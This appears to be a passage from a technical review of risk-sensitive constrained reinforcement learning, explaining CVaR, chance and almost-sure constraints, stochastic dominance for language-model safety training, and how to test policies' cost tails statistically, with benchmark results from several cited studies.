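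The drawback of this sensitivity is that the estimate depends on few episodes. Keswani and colleagues bound the error in CVaR by the typical error of the network's predictions divided by $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The CVaR error can therefore be up to about 3.2 times the typical prediction error for the worst 10% of episodes, and up to 10 times for the worst 1%. A CVaR constraint can also reduce return more than a chance constraint does. If CVaR 0.1 must be at most 25, the robot with two routes can take the fast one on at most 2.5% of trips, and its return falls to about 1.2.

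#### Three ways to misread a CVaR

CVaR is still an average, not a maximum. A policy that costs 250 on one trip in a hundred and nothing otherwise has a CVaR 0.1 of 25, and so does one that costs 2,500 on one trip in a thousand and nothing otherwise.

Papers also use the number beside "CVaR" in opposite ways. Keswani and colleagues use it for the share of worst cases being averaged, whereas *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* uses it for the share left out of the average. "CVaR 0.9" of policy C is therefore 22 under the first convention, which averages the worst 90% of trips, and 200 under the second, which averages the worst 10%. With a limit of 25, C passes under the first convention and fails under the second. The size of the share also matters. Eckel and colleagues tested WCSAC, an algorithm that constrains CVaR, at a level of 0.5, which averages the worst half of outcomes. At that level,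 B and C both have a CVaR of 40.

The third mistake comes from a common shortcut formula. Eckel et al. and Keswani et al. both write CVaR as the average cost of the cases at or above the VaR, which is correct for smooth distributions but can fail when many episodes have exactly the same cost. Policy C has a 90% VaR of 0, and every trip costs 0 or more, so the shortcut averages all trips and returns the mean cost, 20. A developer using it would conclude that C has no tail risk.

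#### Optimised certainty equivalents

Another formula for CVaR avoids this problem and leads to a wider family of measures:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t \Big\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - t,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

For policy C, the minimum is at $t = 0$, and the result is 20/0.1 = 200. Replacing $\max(u, 0)/\alpha$ with other functions of the excess $u = C - t$ gives the *optimised certainty equivalents*, which weight high costs in different ways.

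*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses them because, for a fixed $t$, each one is an average of a modified reward or cost. A standard training algorithm can then train the policy while an outer loop adjusts $t$ and the multipliers. The paper applies the measure to single steps rather than to episode totals. If each unsafe step costs 1, then 2% of all steps are unsafe under A, B and C alike, so without discounting the CVaR 0.1 of a step's cost is 0.2 for all three. Because this measure pools the steps of disastrous trips with those of all other trips, it can limit severe moments, but a customer worried about severe trips needs CVaR on the totals.

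### Doing better than an existing system

A company that replaces one system with another may promise only that the new one is safer. A lower average cost is weak support for that promise, because the new system could still have a worse tail. *First-order stochastic dominance* is a much stronger basis. It requires that, for every cost level $t$, the new system's chance of exceeding $t$ is no higher than the old system's. The new system's average cost is then no higher either, and neither are its VaR and CVaR at any level.

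Most pairs of policies cannot be ordered this way. For each of A, B and C, there is some cost level that it is more likely to exceed than either of the others. Two policies with the same average cost can be ordered this way only if their cost distributions are identical.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* applies the idea to language models in a method called RAD, short for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance. RAD compares the harmfulness scores of the new model's answers with those of a reference model, usually the model before safety training. Since strict dominance is hard to train for, RAD relaxes it to

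$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\; 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

At each level $q$, the formula measures how much lower the new model's cost is than the reference's, and counts zero where it is higher. The weights $w(q)$ let the developer emphasise part of the range. Equal weights correspond to the average, and weighting only the top 10% corresponds to CVaR 0.1. In training, the method samples answers, sorts their costs by quantile, and computes the policy update using a smoothed form of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another.

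The relaxed constraint counts the levels at which the new model improves on the reference and ignores those at which it is worse. Suppose policy A is the reference, policy C is the new system, and $\kappa = 10$, as in the experiments. With equal weights, C scores 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 and passes. It also passes with all the weight on the worst 10%, where it beats A at the levels from 90% to 98% and scores 10 × 0.08 × 20 = 16. Yet its CVaR 0.1 is 200, against 20 for A. The theorem in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* accounts for this by subtracting the shortfall, the weighted amount by which C is worse than A, which here is 196. According to the paper, the shortfall typically approaches zero as training converges, but a reader of a RAD result should ask for both the score and the shortfall.

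The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and compared seven choices of weights with Safe RLHF under a limit of −10 on average cost. The table gives the share of answers that the cost model classified as safe, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, weights as for VaR | 88% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% |
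| RAD, linearly rising weights | 94% |
| RAD, three other rising weights | 96% each |
| RAD, weights as for CVaR | 97% |

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, the versions with equal weights and VaR weights did slightly worse than Safe RLHF, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The gain came from emphasising the tail. The CVaR version had a lower cost in its tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost. It was also less helpful, as were the VaR and linear versions, since the reward model more often scored Safe RLHF's answers higher than theirs. The other four were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

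On HarmBench, prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version's answer to Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of pairs, preferred Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, and judged the rest ties. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Versions with other weightings did better against Safe RLHF. The version whose weights rise as a power was preferred in 30.4% of pairs to Safe RLHF's 20.7%, and the exponential version in 28.0% to 19.9%.

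A model that dominates its reference is safer than the reference, but the reference may not be very safe. A replacement for a dangerous system could give fewer harmful answers at every level of severity and still be too dangerous to release. A customer who needs an absolute limit on harm has to add it as a separate requirement.

### Keeping every trip within the limit

An almost-sure budget removes the average altogether:

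$$P\Big(\sum_t c_t \le 25\Big) = 1.$$

Only A of the three policies meets this budget. To stay within it, a robot has to know how much remains. The robot may reach the same crossing on two trips, once with 20 units left and once with none, and it should take a risk only on the first. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that a policy that does not remember its past costs can be arbitrarily worse than one that does.

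Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore gives the policy a running balance as an extra input. As Wachi and colleagues set out the idea, the balance $b$ starts at the budget and falls with each cost:

$$b_0 = 25, \qquad b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and $b$ is the remaining budget. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within 25 exactly when no step's cost exceeds the budget remaining before it. The limit on a whole trip thus becomes a limit on each step, and training can penalise any step that takes $b$ below zero.

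In practice, a neural network that learns from penalties may still exceed its budget. Chemingui and colleagues found that, during the last fifth of training, Sauté RL kept over 99% of episodes within a cost budget of 25 on two tasks in which a robot circles. On two tasks in which the robot looks for goals among hazards, it kept only 56% and 58% within budget. "Almost surely" describes the constraint that Sauté RL was designed to satisfy, which these trained robots did not meet.

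Discounting can mislead here just as it does under an average budget. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the unspent budget grows by about 1% at each step. A robot could commit no violations for 138 steps and then one at each of the remaining 862, and its discounted total would still be just under 25, so every episode would meet the budget "with probability one".

The probability also depends on the model of the world used to calculate it. A policy that crashes on ice can satisfy the constraint in a simulator where the pavement is never icy. If the model instead gives every kind of accident a small chance, there may be no useful policy that meets the limit, because an event with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as a common one. Designers may respond by leaving the rarest events out of the model, so judging the claim requires knowing which ones they left out.

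#### Why these limits are hard to plan for

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* limits the accumulated cost at every moment. If costs are never negative, this is the same as limiting the total. The two limits differ when costs can be negative, as when refuelling a car offsets the fuel it has used. The car could then meet a limit on the total even if it ran out of fuel halfway. Planning under an every-moment limit is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

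This is true even with one state, two actions and no randomness. Suppose a robot is offered a series of items, each with a value and a weight, and can take or leave each one. If the total weight may not exceed the budget, choosing the most valuable set is the knapsack problem, a standard example of a hard problem in computer science. The task is easy if only the average total weight must stay within the budget. The robot takes items in order of value per unit of weight, and tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to take the first one that would go over.

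The size of the problem depends on how finely the designer grades the costs. If each violation costs 1 and the limit is 25, the balance has only 26 possible values, and tracking it makes the problem at most 26 times larger. If costs are arbitrary decimals, the number of possible balances can become very large. The paper therefore rounds costs down, which gives a policy that earns at least the best return possible within the budget but may exceed the budget by a small amount that the designer sets in advance. With two limits, such as fuel and time, even finding a policy that respects both at every moment is NP-hard.

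Another advantage of limits that hold at every moment is that the best policy never needs to choose actions at random, because any random policy has a deterministic counterpart that never incurs more cost and earns at least as much reward. This removes the objection that chance decides how a customer or a road user fares.

Slightly tightening a per-trip cap can sharply reduce return. Suppose the delivery robot also has the middle route (cost 25, return 3). It earns 3 under a cap of 25 per trip and 1 under a cap of 24. Lowering an average budget from 25 to 24 would reduce its return only from 3.25 to 3.16.

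### Limiting every step

Some promises are about moments, such as never exceeding the speed limit on any stretch of road. Wachi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of constraint on steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le \xi_t \;\text{ for every step } t, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(c_t \le \xi_t) = 1 \;\text{ for every step } t.$$

The limit $\xi_t$ can change from step to step, as a speed limit changes along a road. The left-hand version is still an average over episodes. If violations under A, B and C are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, each step has an expected cost of 0.02 under all three, so all three meet a limit of 0.025 at every step. All three fail the right-hand version because each sometimes has a step that costs 1.

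Enforcement of the strict version usually happens while the system runs. A *shield* checks each action before the robot carries it out and substitutes a safer one if necessary. Tomashevskiy derives the step limit from the unspent budget:

$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t}\; g_t,$$

where $B$ is the budget, $C_t$ the cost so far and $T - t$ the number of steps left. The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and shrinks in dense or fast-changing traffic. If every action stays within its limit, the total for the trip stays within $B$.

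This rule works best with graded costs. If costs are 0 or 1, as in the benchmark, and the budget is 25 with $g_t = 1$, the step limit starts at 0.025 and stays below 1 until about the last 25 steps. The shield would block every violation until then and allow one at each step afterwards.

Tomashevskiy's cost measures how close a car gets to other vehicles, because collisions are too rare in short simulations to be a useful signal. Across four simulated driving environments, the shield cut the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. Some collisions remained despite a theorem guaranteeing that every action meets the cost limit. The theorem assumes that the shield estimates costs accurately and always has an acceptable fallback action, and it covers the distance-based cost, not collisions. The shielded cars collided less often even though they came closer to other vehicles or the road's edge.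 Their minimum distance was smaller than without the shield by about a fifth in three of the environments and a third in the other.

According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms that guarantee safety during training, and not only afterwards, typically use limits on each step. A team that trains on a real robot may need a step limit for that reason alone. But a strict limit blocks some high-reward actions, including ones that would have turned out well.

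### When the average is the right promise

Some harms are small, recoverable and borne by the party that receives the benefit, such as wear on a company's tyres or minutes of delay to its own vans. The owner bears the total, which is fairly predictable. Over 10,000 independent trips, the expected total is 200,000 under A, B and C alike, with a standard deviation of 4,000 (2%) under B and 14,000 (7%) under C. A limit on CVaR would make the owner give up return to reduce variation that already averages out over many trips. This reasoning would not hold if one bad trip could bankrupt the company, or if the delays always fell on the same customer.

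An average can also be a reasonable choice when it is not quite what the customer wants. It fits the standard training methods, and the algorithms in open-source libraries mostly work with average or almost-sure budgets. A developer can estimate an average from all the episodes, while CVaR 0.1 depends on the worst tenth. Stricter measures also reduce return, and they protect nobody if the return becomes too low for the system to be worth running. Wachi and colleagues state that constraints with probability one usually bring more safety and less reward, and that the choice depends on the level of safety the application needs.

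A single system can also combine different kinds of constraints, as the framework of Lee and colleagues allows. A delivery company could put an average budget on delay and tyre wear, a chance constraint on collisions with people, and a strict limit on speed near schools, so that it would lose return only where the harm justifies it.

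## Measuring how cost is spread over episodes

CVaR, the exceedance probability and the expected cost all describe every episode a policy could produce, and nobody can run them all. Vignola and colleagues note that they can only estimate the expected cost, and they do so by averaging a limited number of separate test runs. The reliability of a reported CVaR of 20 therefore depends on how many episodes the tester collected and how they collected them.

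### Testing a finished policy

A sound test has five steps:

1. *Freeze the policy.* Training stops, and the policy stays the same throughout the test. If the deployed system will choose actions at random, the tested one should too.
2. *Fix the conditions.* The tester writes down the start distribution, the episode length and any sensor or motor noise before the first run.
3. *Run many fresh episodes.* Each begins from a newly drawn starting situation, and none comes from training.
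4. *Keep every total.* For each episode, the tester records the plain, undiscounted cost, the return and the number of steps.
5. *Summarise the costs.* The basic figures are the mean, the share of episodes over the budget, CVaR and the largest cost.

These measurements don't require access to the system's internals. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) design their test for a buyer who can only send observations to a supplier's policy and receive actions. They repeat the test at many levels of sensor and motor noise to find the conditions in which the policy remains reliable.

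Freezing the policy matters because the episodes of a training run come from many different policies. For example, Chemingui and colleagues report the shares of episodes within the cost limit over the last fifth of training, and the policy the developer saves may have a higher or lower share.

The episodes also need to be independent. In the factory simulations of *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a robot does several jobs in a row without a reset, so each job starts from the state the previous one left. Counting those jobs as separate observations would understate the uncertainty, so the paper recommends counting whole runs unless the analysis accounts for the dependence. Similarly, if a delivery company's 100 test trips all go down one street, they show little about other streets.

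Each episode's return and length belong in the record alongside its cost, because a policy can have a low cost for the wrong reason. Eckel and colleagues found that, early in training on a hopping robot, one algorithm had lower episode costs than another largely because its episodes ended sooner. To account for this, GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if it exceeds the cost budget or misses the goal, so a robot that stops immediately always fails. This combined failure rate is useful for accepting or rejecting a policy, but a late parcel and an injury both count as one failure, so the tester still needs each episode's cost.

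To estimate CVaR 0.1 from 100 episodes, Tetteh and Fleming sort the costs from lowest to highest, $C_{(1)} \le \dots \le C_{(100)}$, and average the last ten:

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}.$$

If the worst tenth is not a whole number of episodes, the least costly episode in it counts in part. With 25 episodes, the worst tenth is 2.5 episodes, so the tester adds the two highest costs and half of the third highest, then divides by 2.5.

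The share of episodes over budget is not a substitute for CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming trained a robot on a navigation task with different numbers of hazards. With one hazard, 90% of the test episodes were within the budget of 25, and CVaR 0.1 was 41. With two hazards, 94% were within budget, but CVaR 0.1 was 116. The six episodes over budget must have had an average cost of at least 177.

### How often a test misses the tail

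Policy C, which incurs a cost of 1,000 on one trip in fifty and none otherwise, is hard to detect in testing. The chance that ten test episodes include no costly one is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. With 100 episodes the chance is still 13%, and in that case the measured mean, share of episodes over budget, CVaR and largest cost are all zero. A tester needs 149 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one costly episode.

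Even tests that include a costly episode can give estimates far from the true values. The table shows the estimates that 100 episodes of policy C would give. The true mean cost is 20 and the true CVaR 0.1 is 200.

| Costly episodes in the test | Probability | Measured mean | Measured CVaR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 27% | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 18% | 30 | 300 |
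| 4 or more | 14% | 40 or more | 400 or more |

About a third of the tests give a mean above 25, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the policy exceeds its average budget. Two careful testers could report CVaRs of 0 and 400 for the same policy.

Policy B, which costs 100 on a fifth of trips, is much easier to measure. More than 99% of 100-episode tests contain at least ten costly trips, and in those tests the measured CVaR 0.1 is exactly 100. A test of a given size gives less information about bad episodes when they are rarer, even though rare bad episodes are the reason to measure the tail.

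### Intervals around the results

A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the test result reasonably well. The common textbook formula for a share takes the observed share $\hat p$ and adds or subtracts $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. If none of the $n$ episodes was unsafe, the interval runs from zero to zero, which wrongly rules out any chance of an unsafe episode. GS and colleagues reject such formulas because they are unreliable for shares near 0 or 1.

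They use the *Clopper-Pearson* bound instead. It asks how high the true failure probability could be before a result as good as the observed one became too unlikely. After $n$ episodes without a failure, the upper limit at confidence $1-\delta$ is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

If none of $n$ test episodes exceeds the budget, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true share of episodes that do is roughly $3/n$, or 26% after 10 episodes, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. To show at the same confidence level that at most 5% of episodes exceed the budget, a tester needs 59 episodes if none exceeds it, or 93 if one does. To support a limit of one disaster in a million trips, the tester would need about three million trips without a disaster. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, asks anyone who makes a safety claim about rare events to state how much exposure the claim is based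 on.

Many robot tests are much too small for such claims. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tests each method ten times per task and reports the resulting intervals. With a related formula, no successes in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%, and ten successes with a rate as low as 72%. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task to draw conclusions about a single task. Near a 50% success rate, going from ten episodes to 100 narrows the interval from about ±30 points to about ±10. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

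#### The mean

For the mean, the usual interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 times $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the episode costs and $n$ is the number of episodes. With 100 episodes, the margin is 0 for policy A, about 8 for B and about 27 for C. In practice the tester must estimate $s$ from the same episodes, so a test of policy C with no costly trips would again give a margin of zero.

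*Hoeffding's inequality* avoids this by using the largest possible cost instead of the observed spread. If an episode costs between 0 and $b$, then with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \;\le\; \bar{C} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\bar C$ is the measured mean. For episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, $b$ is 1,000. After 100 episodes with a mean of 20, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 142. Bringing it down to the budget of 25 would take about 60,000 episodes.

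*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists alternatives to Hoeffding's inequality, including Bernstein inequalities and newer methods based on betting. Bernstein inequalities use the variance of episode costs as well as their range, so they give tighter bounds when most episodes are low-cost. For policy C after 10,000 episodes, the Hoeffding margin is about 12 and a Bernstein margin is about 5.

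#### CVaR

The tail is harder still. One approach starts with a bound on the whole distribution of costs. Let $F(x)$ be the true share of episodes that cost at most $x$, and $\hat F_n(x)$ the share in a test of $n$ episodes. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, as *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) states it, limits the largest gap between the two:

$$P\Big(\sup_x |\hat F_n(x) - F(x)| > \varepsilon\Big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

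An upper limit on CVaR has to account for error in only one direction, so we can drop the factor of 2. With 100 episodes and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is then 0.122, so the true share of costly episodes may be up to 12.2 percentage points higher than in the test.

The tester then builds the worst distribution that this error allows and calculates its CVaR. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) traces this construction to Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller. The tester moves the lowest-cost share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution to the maximum cost. With 100 episodes, 12.2% of the distribution moves to a cost of 1,000. This covers all of the worst 10%, so the upper limit on CVaR 0.1 is 1,000 whatever costs the test recorded.

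The limit becomes informative at about 150 episodes. After 1,000 episodes without cost, it is 387, which is 15 times the budget. If 1,000 episodes of policy C include the expected 20 costly ones, the limit is 587. After 10,000 episodes with 200 costly ones, it is 322, while the true value is 200.

Other bounds are tighter when the tail is mild. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves one that uses the CVaR itself in place of the maximum cost. The error in such bounds depends on the number of episodes in the tail, so measuring CVaR 0.01 as accurately as CVaR 0.1 can take ten times as many episodes. If costs have no known maximum, the tester has to assume something about how quickly very high costs become rare, and a small test cannot confirm that assumption.

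These intervals are wide because they allow for tails that did not appear in the test. Showing that a tail is bad takes far less data, since a few very high-cost episodes are enough.

### One policy or a training method

Training the same method several times can produce quite different policies by chance, so researchers usually train several and average their expected costs. Suppose five training runs produce policies with expected costs of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 100. The average is 24, within a budget of 25, but the fifth policy's expected cost is four times the budget, and a company might deploy that policy.

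In Tetteh and Fleming's results, a method's average CVaR is sometimes within budget even though at least one of its policies exceeds the budget. On one walking task, five policies from the same method had an average CVaR 0.1 of 10.7, against a budget of 25, but one was at 28.3 and the other four averaged about 6. Another method averaged 15 and 18 on two other tasks, but on each task at least one of its three policies exceeded 25. Tetteh and Fleming therefore call a method safe on a task only if every run is.

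The spread that papers print beside an average can also reveal a problem. Keswani and colleagues train their policies to limit CVaR, but their main results give only the mean cost, from 30 test episodes for each of five training runs. For the hopping robot they report 12.53 ± 23.38 and count it as within the budget of 25. They describe the second number as a standard error across runs, but five averages that are never negative cannot have a standard error larger than their mean. If it is instead the standard deviation over runs or over single episodes, at least one run averaged more than 45 or at least one episode cost more than 45.

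Some statistical advice for reinforcement learning is unsuitable for safety costs. *Physical AI* repeats the advice to use the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the results before averaging. This makes comparisons of reward more stable, but applied to costs it would discard the highest-cost runs, which a safety reader needs to see.

A few safe runs are also weak evidence that the method is reliable. By the Clopper-Pearson bound, three safe runs out of three are compatible with a method that produces an unsafe policy up to 63% of the time. This uncertainty matters much more to a company that retrains every month than to one that has already chosen its policy, because the latter can test that policy on as many episodes as its resources allow.

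### The tails of five standard algorithms

Few papers had measured the tail this way for standard algorithms before Tetteh and Fleming (October 2026) did so for five, all of which constrain the expected cost. Three apply the Lagrangian method to the widely used training algorithms SAC, TRPO and PPO. The fourth, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), limits each change to the policy so that the estimated cost stays within the budget. The fifth, FOCOPS, is a simpler relative of CPO.

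The researchers ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, with a cost budget of 25 and a new obstacle layout in each episode. They calculated the figures for each training run and then averaged them over runs. In PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 the robot has to reach a goal, and in PointButton1 it has to press the right buttons.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR 0.1 | CVaR 0.1 as a multiple of the budget |
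|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
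| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

In every row, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Ten tail episodes per run give a rough estimate, but the costs are so far above the budget of 25 that sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

Only one of the nine rows in the table fits the paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. The other eight have a mean cost of 47 or more, so the mean alone shows that those policies broke their budget. They are evidence that algorithms designed to keep average cost within a budget often fail to do so.

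The exception is CPO on PointGoal1. Its mean cost of 19 is within budget, but its CVaR 0.1 of 139 is more than five times the budget. The worst 10% of episodes account for about 14 of the 19 points of mean cost, and the other 90% average less than 6 each. CPO also made little progress on the task, with a return of 2.9, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25.

### Tightening the constraint on navigation tasks

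An obvious remedy is to constrain cost more strictly, or to constrain the tail directly. Tetteh and Fleming examined 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1, which used four kinds of constraint:

- *Feasibility gating* (13 runs). A neural network predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state. In some versions, the policy pursues reward only where the answer is yes.
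- *Budget as state* (4 runs). The policy sees how much of its budget remains, as in Sauté RL, and receives a penalty instead of reward once it has overspent.
- *Tail-driven multiplier* (12 runs). The Lagrange multiplier responds to the tail of the last ten training episodes, not to their mean. One version uses CVaR 0.1, which for ten episodes is simply the highest cost, so a single episode sets the penalty.
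- *Tail prediction for each action* (9 runs). A network predicts the range of future costs for each action, and the policy pays a penalty for the upper end of that range.

None of the constraints worked. As the penalty on cost increased, the return fell towards zero, while CVaR 0.1 stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and often rose. The settings that kept a high return had a multiplier close to zero and a mean cost far above the budget. On PointButton1, the runs with the last two kinds of constraint had returns near zero and a CVaR 0.1 between 200 and 420.

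A robot can do almost nothing useful and still have a CVaR above 130, because it can drift into a hazard and stay there. Tetteh and Fleming plotted cost over time in single episodes for related policies, and the worst navigation episodes accumulated violations over long stretches. They suggest that a penalty on cost also discourages useful behaviour because the hazards lie in places the robot must pass through to do its task, but they note that the experiment did not isolate the cause.

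### Where tail control succeeded

The outcome differed for locomotion, the benchmark's speed-limit tasks. Tetteh and Fleming used four locomotion and four navigation tasks to test OQ-SAC, a method that penalises predicted tail cost and explores optimistically by trying actions that might be better than currently estimated. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains mean cost. Most figures are averages over three runs.

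| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC mean cost | OQ-SAC CVaR 0.1 | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian mean cost | SAC-Lagrangian CVaR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| Hopper (running) | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 70 | 97 |
| Ant (running) | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d (running) | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
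| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 1.2 | 99 | 397 | −2.6 | 45 | 245 |
| CarButton1 (navigation) | −0.7 | 88 | 468 | −0.3 | 49 | 331 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

OQ-SAC kept CVaR 0.1 within 25 in every run on three of the four locomotion tasks, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. SAC-Lagrangian did so on Ant and Walker2d. No method did so on any navigation task.

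A low mean cost can hide very costly episodes. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC's mean cost of 20 was within budget, but its CVaR 0.1, the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes, was 204. That is about ten times the mean, the most possible when costs are never negative, so nearly all the cost came from those episodes.

The success on locomotion did not depend on constraining the tail. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean cost was also safe in every run, as was a version without the optimistic exploration. In a trial with one training run per setting, SAC-Lagrangian produced tail-safe policies on both tasks when the researchers lowered its cost budget in training from 25 to 10 or 5. This fits the tenfold limit, under which any policy with a true mean cost of at most 2.5 has a CVaR 0.1 of at most 25. On locomotion tasks, training could bring the mean that low without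 giving up the return.

Tetteh and Fleming argue that a tail is controllable when the policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% of them on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes also had high returns, but these made up only 7% of the test episodes. The runners in HalfCheetah and Walker2d can usually stay just under the speed limit and still cover ground, but the robot in the Point tasks moves across a crowded floor and may have no route that is both short and clear.

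The evidence for this explanation is thin. Every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task, and every task without one was a navigation task, so any other difference between the two types could be responsible. The researchers tried to isolate the cause by varying the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while CVaR 0.1 rose from 41 to 82 and 177. With sixteen hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and CVaR reached 397. But no version was safe, the two-hazard version did not fit the pattern, and each result came from a single training run.

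Most of the other results come from three runs, and each CVaR estimate uses ten tail episodes. Episode $i$ also started from the same random seed in every test, so all policies faced the same 100 layouts. This makes comparisons between policies fairer, but averaging over training runs does not remove the luck of which layouts were in the test.

### Other measurements of the tail

An earlier study reported better results on two of the same navigation tasks. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) introduced ORAC in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Tetteh and Fleming later developed OQ-SAC from it. McCarthy and colleagues trained ten policies per setting and tested each on 100 episodes with a budget of 10. On PointGoal1, ORAC had a CVaR 0.25 of 10.0, equal to the budget, and a return of 32.8. SAC-Lagrangian had a higher return, 35.1, but its CVaR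 0.25 was 31.0. On PointButton1, the corresponding version of ORAC was slightly over budget at 12.7, with a return of 11.2 compared with 14.6 for SAC-Lagrangian.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. McCarthy and colleagues shortened the episodes from 1,000 steps to 400, made each simulated step longer and trained for five million steps instead of one million. They also let the Lagrange multiplier adapt, whereas Tetteh and Fleming fixed OQ-SAC's multiplier for each task. The worst quarter of episodes is also a milder test than the worst tenth, since a CVaR 0.25 of 10 allows a CVaR 0.1 of up to 25, or 2.5 times the budget. Even so, ORAC's tail was much closer to its budget than any in the first table of Tetteh and Fleming, which suggests that the training set-up, as well as the hazards, contributed to the failure on PointGoal1.

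Chemingui and colleagues measure the share of episodes within the budget, not how far the others exceed it. On PointGoal1, with ten million training steps, their method SteinGate kept 98.7% of late training episodes within the budget of 25, and those episodes had an average return of 9.8. CPO kept only 25.8% within budget, with an average return of 19.2 in those episodes. SteinGate's 98.7% is impressive, but it does not show how far the other 1.3% of episodes exceeded the budget. If they cost 1,000 each, CVaR 0.1 could be as high as about 150.

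Chemingui and colleagues also tested EVO, which *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as achieving "zero constraint violations". That paper's training curves show the mean cost over six runs staying below 25, so the phrase refers to the average. In their tests, 1.2% of EVO's late training episodes on PointGoal1 exceeded the cost limit, and its return was only 3.7.

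EVO estimates the tail by fitting a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the costs above a threshold. A tester could do the same after training to estimate costs rarer than any in the test, provided the test included some costly episodes. But EVO typically fits the curve to about 20 samples, and according to the paper, a single extreme value can distort the fit when data are scarce.

Some papers report only whether each episode had a violation. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) runs 100 test episodes and counts an episode as a violation if it has any safety penalty. This is a good measure when every violation is serious. Zero violations in 100 episodes would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 3%.

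Results from smaller tests depend more on chance. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Eckel and colleagues measured costs over only ten episodes after each of three training runs, then averaged the results across runs. Their CVaR 0.5 therefore averages only the five highest-cost episodes per run. For CPO on PointGoal1, they report a mean cost of 42.6 and a CVaR 0.5 of 85.2, exactly twice the mean, so the five lower-cost episodes in each test had zero cost.

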